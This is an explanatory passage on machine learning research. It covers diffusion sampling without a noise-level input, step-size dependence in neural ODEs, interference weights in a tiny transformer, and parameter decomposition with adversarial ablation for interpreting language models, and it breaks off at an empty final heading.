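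Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, tested another prediction of this account, that networks without t should fail in spaces with few dimensions. They placed points from two-dimensional circles in spaces with 2, 8, 32 or 128 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, networks without t produced diffuse, noisy samples. In 8 and 32 dimensions, flow matching without t produced clean circles, but a model that predicts noise left more scattered points. In 128 dimensions, both worked. The circles were the same each time, so the improvement must come from the extra dimensions, as the theory predicts.

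### Why one sampler fails

A small error in each step can still add up over a hundred steps. Sun and colleagues derived a bound on the total. A sampler multiplies the current image by κᵢ, adds ηᵢ times the network's output, and may add fresh noise. If removing t changes the best output at step i by at most δᵢ, that step adds an error of at most Bᵢ = |ηᵢ|δᵢ. Later steps can magnify this error by up to a factor Aᵢ, which depends on their κ and η and on how sensitive the network's output is to its input. The final images with and without t then differ by at most

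A₀B₀ + A₁B₁ + … + A_{N−1}B_{N−1}.

Later steps can turn a small error into a large one. If each of 50 steps enlarges the error by 10%, an error of 0.01 grows to about 1.2.

One can compute the bound from the dataset and the sampler's settings before training any network. For a deterministic sampler with 100 steps, the bound was orders of magnitude higher for DDIM than for EDM, uEDM or flow matching. That matches the table, though four models is a small sample for testing a predictor. The bound also can't explain why flow matching sometimes improved, because it measures only the distance from the sampler that is given t, not image quality.

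Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues trace the failure to what the network predicts. DDIM's network predicts noise, and the sampler effectively divides errors in this prediction by the remaining noise level. When that level is 0.01, a prediction error of 0.01 becomes an error of about 1. A flow-matching sampler uses the predicted velocity directly, so an error of 0.01 stays the same size. Models that predict the clean image divide by an even smaller number, but their prediction errors shrink fast enough near the end of sampling to compensate.

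Sun and colleagues' conclusion that noise prediction "structurally fails" without t is too strong. iDDPM also predicts noise, and with a random sampler, removing t raised its FID by a moderate 2.38, to 5.51. When they varied the randomness in DDIM's sampler, more randomness consistently gave better images. They suggest that fresh noise lets errors at different steps partly cancel. But there is also evidence that noise prediction is more fragile. When they changed iDDPM to predict the clean image, removing t raised its FID by only 0.69, though the version with t was worse to begin with.

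Flow matching may have improved because the stated noise level can be wrong. After several imprecise steps, an image may contain more or less noise than the sampler's schedule specifies. This mismatch doesn't affect a network that estimates t from the image. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues report that Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2026) gave this explanation for the good results of some other denoisers. The flow-matching scores above fit the explanation. When the network was given the noise level, FID improved from 3.01 to 2.53 as the solver became more accurate, but without it the score stayed between 2.61 and 2.63. Differences this small could also be due to chance, since there is only one score per setting.

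### Neural ODEs and solver steps

A flow-matching sampler solves a differential equation in steps, but its network learns the velocity at randomly chosen points without running the solver, so it cannot adapt to a particular step size during training. A neural ODE usually can, because training runs the solver and adjusts the parameters according to the result.

A neural ODE (short for ordinary differential equation) defines a network by

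dz/dt = f(z, t),

where f is itself a small neural network. The input sets z at time 0, the equation determines how z changes, and a final layer reads the answer from z at time 1. Here t is the time in the equation rather than a noise level.

A computer usually can't solve such an equation exactly, so it moves forward in steps. The simplest method, Euler's, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step of length h:

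z(t + h) ≈ z(t) + h · f(z(t), t).

The daily update of the bucket model in the previous section was an Euler step with h equal to one day.

For dz/dt = −z, starting from z = 1, one step of length 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Two steps of length 0.5 take z to 0.5 and then 0.25. Four steps give 0.316, a hundred give 0.366, and the exact answer is e⁻¹, or about 0.368. More accurate methods, such as the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), combine several evaluations of f in each step.

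An Euler step adds something to z, as does a layer with a skip connection. *DiffEqFlux.jl* (2019) points out that a neural ODE solved by Euler's method is therefore equivalent to a residual network, or ResNet, a common kind of image network built from such layers. Neural ODEs are attractive because small steps should approximate a continuous process, to which the mathematics of differential equations applies.

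Training can break this connection. Suppose a network has to turn 1 into a negative number and −1 into a positive one, and it solves dz/dt = −az in a single Euler step. With a = 2, the step takes 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, as required. The network gets these answers only because its solver is inaccurate, since the exact solution takes 1 to 0.135 and −1 to −0.135, which both have the wrong sign. Two Euler steps take both inputs to 0, and four steps give both outputs the wrong sign.

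It also swaps 1 and −1, which no solution of this equation can do. The two paths would have to cross, but exact solutions of an equation dz/dt = f(z) can't cross if f is reasonably smooth, because only one path is possible from any given point.

### What the step-size sweep found

Ott, Katiyar and colleagues showed in *ResNet After All?* (2020) that trained neural ODEs can behave like this example. They trained each model with one of many step sizes, then ran it with others. Their main tasks were CIFAR-10 and points on three concentric circles, where the inner and outer circles belong to the same class.

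They trained some models with Euler's method and others with RK4. The test step was 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the training step, and they also tested the Euler models with two more accurate methods. For solvers with adaptive step sizes, they varied the error tolerance by a factor of ten in each direction. They averaged the results over five runs, excluding seeds for which training failed.

When training and testing used the same step size, accuracy showed no clear dependence on it. For example, a model trained on the circles with only two solver steps was very accurate, but its accuracy fell sharply with a more accurate solver. The paths of points from different classes crossed, and the final layer relied on this crossing to separate the classes, which it could no longer do when the solver took four steps.

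Models trained with steps below some critical size didn't have this problem. Their accuracy stayed about the same with any solver at least as precise as the one used in training. Ott and colleagues conclude that only these models correspond to a differential equation. The others are ordinary residual networks that depend on the exact number of steps.

This can happen even when paths don't cross. Ott and colleagues also used an equation that makes points spiral outwards. With Euler steps of about 0.003, the errors moved the points to where a straight line could separate the two classes, which wasn't possible with steps ten times smaller. The error at each step was small, but the errors accumulated in a consistent direction that a final layer could use.

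To avoid a search over step sizes, Ott and colleagues proposed adjusting the step during training. Every 50 updates, the software also runs a batch of examples with a more accurate solver. If the two solvers' accuracy differs by more than 10 percentage points, the software halves the step. Otherwise, it makes the step 10% longer. This table compares the method with a search over fixed step sizes. The last two rows come from *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper.

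| Task | Evaluations of f around the critical step size | Accuracy in the search | Average evaluations with adjustment | Accuracy with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 65–129 | 98.7% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| A ball rolling into one of three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |

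The two artificial tasks needed more steps than the image datasets. In the rolling-ball task, a real differential equation generates the data, but the model's paths still crossed when it was trained with steps of 1/8. They didn't cross when it was trained with steps of 1/256.

The critical numbers depend on the 10-point margin, since Ott and colleagues used the same rule to find them. That margin is wide enough that a model that lost 8 points with a finer solver would pass. The networks were also deliberately simple, which explains their low accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the critical step size could be quite different in a larger model. But a sharp drop in accuracy under a more accurate solver is good evidence that a model depends on the step size, whatever the margin.

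This dependence may not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions, because they can keep using the original solver. It matters to someone who wants to apply a theorem about differential equations, for example to argue that small changes in the input can't change the output much.

### Later work on the step size

One response is to train with more accurate solvers. According to Ott and colleagues, Queiruga and colleagues (2020) also found that models trained with Euler's method could do much worse with a more accurate solver, and recommended training with higher-order methods. Using a solver that chooses its own step sizes does not fully solve the problem. Ott and colleagues saw the same dependence when the tolerance was too loose, and *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization* (2025) warns that such solvers may behave unpredictably on new data.

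*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the distance between a residual network and the corresponding differential equation. The bound goes to zero as layers are added only if the layers change smoothly from one to the next. The paper also proves that training preserves this smoothness in a simple case, with linear layers and a small enough initial loss.

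*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) starts from neural ODEs and acknowledges that a model may overfit the time steps of its training data. It proves that, for any desired accuracy, some network achieves it at a certain step size and at all smaller ones, but training may not find such a network. *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) keeps the solver's steps at least as long as the time between training observations, because the model can't have learned anything reliable about shorter intervals.

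Other papers report how sensitive their models are to the solver, but not all of them test for the dependence that Ott and colleagues found. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) trained networks with three solvers and found no significant difference in how the loss fell. *INDEQS* (2026) compared error and training time across solvers and step sizes. Beyond a certain point, smaller steps increased training time but hardly improved accuracy. Both studies compare models trained with different solvers, and Ott and colleagues also found little difference in such comparisons. The dependence appears only when a model is trained with one solver and run with another.

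A loss of accuracy with shorter steps is stronger evidence against a valid differential equation than a loss with longer steps, because shorter steps should make the numerical solution more accurate. In *LLMODE* (2026), a forecasting model, doubling the step size raised the mean absolute error from 0.0973 to 0.1039. Longer steps make any numerical solution less accurate, so this small increase is compatible with a valid differential equation. LLMODE also replaced Euler's method with RK4 and concluded that Euler was already accurate enough.

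The step size does not appear in dz/dt = f(z, t), so a sweep over only the formula's terms would miss it. Sensitivity sweeps should therefore include quantities that shouldn't matter according to the formula, such as the solver, its step size and its tolerance. The number of inner learning steps in a test-time training layer was a similar case. Such a sweep needs more than two values. For example, Ott and colleagues constructed an equation whose numerical paths don't cross with steps of 1, cross with steps of 1/2, and don't cross with even smaller steps.

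## Large weights that do not affect a small language model's predictions

Many of the largest connections in a small language model have almost no effect on its predictions. We can see this in a transformer with a single layer, because we can rewrite most of it as tables of connections between recognizable things such as words. These tables almost let us read the trained parameters directly, as one reads the slope of a fitted line. That would be easier than changing something in the model and measuring the result, as most of the tests so far did, but a large entry does not always mark an important connection.

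### A transformer as a sum over paths

As described earlier, a transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. With one layer and no normalization, the total has three parts: the vector e for the current token and its position, the attention output h, and the feedforward output m. A final matrix U turns the total into logits:

(e + h + m)U = eU + hU + mU.

Each term on the right is what one path through the network adds to the logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this expansion to study small models with attention but no feedforward blocks.

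Multiplying the matrices along a path gives *virtual weights*, which connect the start of the path to its end. Suppose the vector for one token is (1, 2) and another token's column in U is (3, 1). The virtual weight between them is 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5, which is not stored as a parameter in the network. The direct path adds 5 to the second token's logit whenever the first is the current token. If an attention head gives an earlier token an attention weight of 0.4, it adds 0.4 times that token's virtual weights for the path through the head to the logits.

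The direct path has access only to the current token and its position, so it can mostly learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An attention head can also use an earlier token, but the current token determines only how strongly the head attends to the earlier one, and the earlier one determines which continuations the head promotes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The virtual weights therefore contain useless connections that come with the useful ones.

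### Superposition and interference

*Superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a more general source of useless connections. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being French text, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks can store extra features in directions that aren't perpendicular if each feature is rarely active.

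Five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. We can measure how strongly each feature is present by taking the dot product with its direction. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The false readings are called *interference*. A ReLU removes the negative ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes the positive ones too, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

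This fails when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. Each active feature then has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a readout of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction and the ReLU, only the inactive feature has a nonzero output. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of them, so the network can represent five features instead of two and make occasional mistakes.

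Connections between such features interfere as well. A short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) works out by how much. If the network needs a weight w from feature i to feature j, the same matrices also produce a weight from feature k to feature l of

w · (similarity of i and k) · (similarity of j and l),

where similarity means the dot product of the two directions. If both similarities are 0.5, a useful weight of 8 adds an unwanted 2 to the other connection. Thousands of useful weights can each add a little to the same unwanted one. The results are *interference weights*, which by one common definition are virtual weights that are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

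*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) found that the useful weights matched across small networks trained from different seeds, but the interference weights did not. In the simplest networks, the interference weights were also smaller, so one could remove them by ignoring small weights. This would not work in a more realistic network, which compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, because the sizes of the two kinds overlapped. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary, and their networks used artificial data with known features.

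### Expanding 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer, with one layer, four attention heads, a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out biases and normalization, because normalization would rescale each path by a factor that depends on all the others, so the virtual weights would not be fixed.

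A feedforward block is nonlinear, so one can't multiply matrices through it. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a *transcoder*, a wider network that approximates the block using 4,096 features, each active on relatively few inputs. Paths can start or end at a feature. The transcoder doesn't match the block exactly, so they add the remaining error back to the logits as a separate correction that isn't part of any virtual weight.

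The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Connecting everything gives six families of weights:

| Start of the connection | End of the connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logit | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Logit | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position, through one head | Logit | 83.9 million |
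| Attended token or position, through one head | Feature | 83.9 million |
| Current token or position | Attention score of another token or position, in one head | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, over a hundred times the number of parameters, so they can't all vary independently. For example, only 2.1 million parameters determine the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to logits.

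### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They define it as

½ · E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists what the weight adds to each logit and p lists the model's output probabilities. The variance weights each logit by its probability, and E is the average over text. This is an estimate, based on Fisher information, of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would have a variance of zero, as it should, because the softmax would cancel it.

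For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

½ · w² · E[s² · p_j(1 − p_j)],

where s is how active the start of the connection is. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 nats (the unit of the loss −ln p). A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08 nats, almost 18,000 times as much. The larger weight hardly matters, because tripling or halving a tiny probability leaves it tiny.

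A weight's *helpfulness* is the average change in loss when one removes it. If the loss goes up, the weight was helping, and if it goes down, the weight was harmful. For a weight to a single logit, removal changes the loss on one token by

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the token that comes next,

and by the logarithm alone if it isn't. With w = 1, s = 1 and p_j = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when j comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. If the model gives j this probability every time the weight is active, the weight is helpful only if j actually comes next more than 13.5% of the time.

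Most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others, so finding out whether a weight is helpful on average takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that end inside the model, so they measured it only for their worked examples and for random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

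### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appeared in capitals in the training data. After "IN", the model should predict "E". None of the model's three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path adds most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feedforward path to "ATION". But "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, and the scores are summed, so a token that gets 2 from each path beats one that gets 5 from one path and −1 from each of the other two.

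The direct path combines virtual weights from the current token and from its position. The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, yet the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions". Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that the model has learned to continue "IN" with "utions".

This weight must therefore be harmful on that data. Because "utions" is never the next token, only the logarithm in the formula for helpfulness applies, and it is always negative for a positive weight. Removing the weight would lower the loss every time "IN" appears. The harm is small because other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

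If the connection from "IN" to "utions" had its own parameter, and training had found the best value for it, removing the connection couldn't lower the training loss, because training could have set that parameter to zero. So something must have kept training from doing that. Turner and colleagues attribute it to superposition, since changing this weight means changing vectors that thousands of other connections also use. They are probably right, but the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have made the weight smaller. Training the model further would help distinguish the two explanations.

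Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top-ranked tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

### When weight size misleads

Among the weights from "IN", size is only weakly related to effectiveness. The weights also differ much less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the highest. Effectiveness varies continuously, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights.

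Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote a Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same result, so this feature alone would give good reason to trust weight size. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful.

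Effectiveness is a better guide, but it doesn't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. For the French feature, the two are mixed through much of the upper range of effectiveness. To see how common this is, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to include many with extreme effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle range, some weights were helpful and some were harmful. At the top, all the weights in the sample were helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weight size separated helpful weights from harmful ones in some families but not in others.

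Mathematics explains part of this result. In a context where the model's probabilities are exactly right, removing a weight raises the expected loss by the KL divergence, which is the quantity that effectiveness estimates and is never negative. A weight can therefore be harmful only if some of the model's predictions are wrong. A very effective weight can be harmful only if the errors are large, and training removes large errors first.

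### Two position inputs that nearly cancel

One transcoder feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code that list declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature detects where a line break occurs. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight.

But position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite effect. Turner and colleagues plotted the two position inputs against each other across 271 stretches of text and fitted a line with a slope of −0.993 (r² = 0.912), so when the direct input rises by 1, the input through attention falls by almost exactly 1. Their sum is roughly constant and never more than about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

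Suppose the direct input is 6 at one position and 2 at another, and the input through attention is −5 at the first and −1 at the second. The total is 1 at both positions. Removing only the direct input would leave −5 and −1, so the feature would depend on position. Removing both inputs would lower the total by 1 at each position, which a slightly lower threshold could make up for. Each input therefore looks important when removed alone, even though the two together have almost no effect. This is the reverse of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where removing one part did little because another could stand in for it.

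The weights with the highest effectiveness and helpfulness better explain the feature, which picks out line breaks in code. Attention to tokens such as "public" and ");" signals that the text is code, and it does so about equally for line breaks and other whitespace. The other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, which cancel the signal. If the threshold is 10 and attention supplies 12, a line break activates the feature, but a whitespace token with a weight of −8 doesn't.

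### How many weights a description would need

If interference weights are the reason a network is hard to read, removing them might leave a short list of connections that explains its predictions. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The perplexity column is calculated from the loss.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Increase in perplexity |
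|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 7.3% |

By this measure, the least effective 45% of virtual weights are decorative as a group, and the least effective 70% are nearly so. Removing the 70% increases the loss by not much more than the loss varies between seeds in the 300-million-parameter models described earlier. Removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the transformer's parameters, so this result doesn't mean that 70% of those parameters could be deleted.

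Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage, except among negative weights from features to logits, where it did less. A likely reason for the exception is that the effectiveness formula underestimates strong suppression. Suppose a weight of −10 holds a token's probability down to one in a million. The formula gives an effectiveness of 0.00005 nats, but removing the weight would raise the probability to about 2%, and the actual KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, over 400 times as much. The earlier rain example also showed that Fisher information can be inaccurate for large changes.

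Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million. When only 1% remain, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the predictions are much worse.

A better measure than effectiveness might not shorten the list enough either. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights in the whole model. Reading one per second without stopping would take five years. Removing any one of them makes the model slightly worse on average, so a description that leaves them out omits something that contributes to the predictions. Some may be positive only by chance, but tens of percent remain after excluding those whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

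Many of these effects are tiny, so a useful description would have to include less than the 47.6% suggests. When Turner and colleagues added up the positive helpfulness values in the sample, the top 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the total, and the top 13.6% for 99%. That would still be about 8 million and 45 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. These figures depend on individual effects adding up, which they don't always do, as the cancelling position inputs show.

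They suspect that the problem lies in the units of description rather than in the model. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word promotes each of 1,000 tokens that begin one. A table of tokens needs a million entries to record this, and none of them is interference. A description in terms of word endings and word beginnings needs only one entry. Nobody has yet found such units for this model, and several of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things.

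### Larger models and unusual text

It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary language models, which have many layers and normalization. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. This suggests that interference is common in that model too, but the earlier work on it didn't measure how those weights affect the loss. Measuring this for every weight would be impractical, because ten million features form 100 trillion pairs, and calculating helpfulness for all the weights would have taken too much compute even in the tiny model.

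Effectiveness and helpfulness also depend on the text used to measure them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little on ordinary text because other paths outweigh it, but they might not on an unusual string. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. They think research on whether a model has the right goals can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

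## Finding which parameters a language model needs for a given input

Effectiveness and helpfulness, the two measures in the previous section, are averages over a large amount of text, so a weight can score low on both and still be essential for a few inputs. *Parameter decomposition* is a way to work out both how to divide a model's parameters into parts and which parts the model needs for each input.

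### Why weights, matrices and heads can be the wrong parts

Suppose a layer computes y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, and its input is always a multiple of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both weights then affect the output for every nonzero input. But we can write the same function as

y = 2.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂).

The second part is zero for the input (1, 1), and the first part is zero for (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one of the two parts, but we wouldn't discover this by removing one weight at a time.

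A whole matrix is too coarse a unit because the model multiplies every input by it. Attention heads are unreliable units because one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one job. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in the second layer of a small language model. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but most of the other heads also attend to recent tokens. Removing a single part of the query matrix, which spans several heads, sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Removing other parts made no visible difference. The first head also responds to punctuation and line breaks, through a different part of the key matrix.

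### The definition of causal importance

The method behind this result extends an earlier one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each U and V is a vector. The matrix U₁V₁ᵀ multiplies U₁ by the dot product of the layer's input with V₁, so its output is zero when the input is perpendicular to V₁. Such a matrix is called a *subcomponent*, because several of them may belong to one larger component. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition. An older method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, made each component as large as the entire network, so it needed too much memory for anything but toy models.

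The *causal importance* of a subcomponent for a given input is a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, one can remove the subcomponent by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. If g is 1, it has to stay. To express this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1. With g = 0 it can be anything from 0, which removes the subcomponent, to 1, which leaves it intact. The importances are correct if the output stays approximately the same for every possible combination of the r values.

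### A two-component example

In the example above, call the first part A and the second part B. With masks, the layer computes

y = 2.5m_A(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5m_B(x₁ − x₂).

For the input (1, 1) this is 5m_A. The mask on A has to be 1, while the mask on B makes no difference, so A has an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. For (1, −1) the importances are reversed. If we had used the two original weights as the components, both would have an importance of 1 for both inputs. The decomposition into A and B is better because each input needs fewer components.

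The words "in any combination" matter when components cancel. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit on some input and component B subtracts 5. The total is 5m_A − 5m_B, which is 0 when both are intact or both are removed, but 5 when only B is removed. Both would seem unimportant in a test that only removed them together, but the definition gives each an importance of 1. The two position inputs to the line-break feature in the previous section nearly cancel in this way, so by this definition the network needs both.

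In the earlier backup example, the output is the larger of two equal parts, so the network needs only one of them, and the definition doesn't determine which.

The strict definition also rules out a trivial solution. Each text in the training data could have its own component, with parameters that reproduce the network's output for that text, marked as unimportant for all other texts. Each text would then need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table from which we could learn nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this solution fails if unimportant components may also stay switched on, because the components for other texts would then interfere with the output.

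### Training the decomposition

Nobody can check every combination of masks, so the method samples them during training. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors U and V, and also a second network that predicts the importances from the original network's internal activations. The original network doesn't change. The 2025 version penalizes three things:

- any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights
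- any difference between the original output and the output with random masks, where each r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1
- high importances, through the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive constant.

Without the third penalty, the second network could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, and the masks would never change anything.

Random masks rarely come close to the worst combination. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit, another 100 each subtract 0.1, and all 200 are marked unimportant. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.4, but removing only the subcomponents that subtract changes it by 10.

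The 2026 version therefore adds *adversarial ablation*. An optimizer adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to make the output as different as possible from the original, and training works to reduce that difference. To save computation, the optimizer starts each batch of text with the r values from the previous batch and updates them three times. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial ablation, an adversary could make the output worse than random guessing by changing only subcomponents marked as unimportant.

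Another new penalty discourages subcomponents from being important too often. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at s positions in a batch and 0 everywhere else, the penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). This expression equals 2 · log₂ 3 = 3.17 for one subcomponent that the network needs at two positions, but totals only 2 for two subcomponents that it needs at one position each. The penalty therefore favors using separate subcomponents for unrelated jobs that could share one.

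### How much of the model 205 subcomponents explain

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the test model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which contain 28 million parameters, but not the token embeddings, which contain the rest. The decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 of them were important often enough to count as in use. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 of those in use, or 2.1%. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them contain at most 0.8 million numbers.

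The next table shows the loss with different masks. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
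| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the 205 subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, a 26% increase in perplexity. Random masks raise it less because, on average, they leave half of each unimportant subcomponent in place. If the unimportant subcomponents made no difference, the loss would be the same in both cases, so together they must contribute something useful.

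The decomposition also fails against an adversary that optimizes for long enough. In this test, the adversary started afresh and had to use the same r values for 128 passages of 512 tokens. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats, and the text the model generated still made some sense. The divergence was 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 nats after 320. A uniform distribution over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats.

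### A query that the model needs only after certain words

One subcomponent of the second layer's query matrix responds strongly to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remains". But the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is" or "it seems". The subcomponent still responds strongly after "he" or "they", but is usually unimportant there.

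In the attention formula, a query has an effect only if a key matches it. This subcomponent of the query matrix mainly matches two subcomponents of the key matrix. One responds to "it", and the other to "there", "here" and, less strongly, "it". If none of these words has appeared, the query subcomponent has little to match, so removing it hardly changes the attention weights. Someone who tested it only on sentences with "he" and "they" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

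Bushnaq and colleagues based this interpretation on example sentences and on the dot products between query and key subcomponents. They also found the match is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importances, with a penalty that favoured keeping as few subcomponents as possible. One search simply removed everything else. The other also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks. These are the probabilities of "her" for the two results:

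| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Random masks on the others | Adversarial masks on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four of them use attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the first four from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so this explanation is partly right. The six are also among the most influential of the 150.

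The six subcomponents are still far from a complete explanation, because the adversary can eliminate the prediction without changing any of them. The original model also contains paths that favour other words, and subcomponents that suppress those paths. Removing all of these at once hides the effects of both, whereas the adversary keeps the competing paths and removes the subcomponents that suppress them. A search with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way.

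Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem wherever researchers find a subnetwork by masking parts of a network without an adversary, which includes much of the earlier work on circuits. They also doubt the small subnetworks because these often do better than the original model. That is weaker evidence, because the 150 subcomponents raise the probability of "her" even further, to 1.000. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the original model's probability. The adversarial test also favours the 150 subcomponents, because the search that found them used the same kind of adversary.

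A second example gives evidence that depends less on the adversary. After "< u , v", the original model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last position lowers this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subnetwork of 158 subcomponents for this prediction and removed the corresponding ones from it. When they ran the subnetwork alone, the probability stayed at about 1.000. So running even a carefully chosen subnetwork by itself can fail to show what an ablation does to the full model. With adversarial masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell to 0.021, much as in the original model, although the adversary may have caused some of that drop.

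### Circuits in models with few connections

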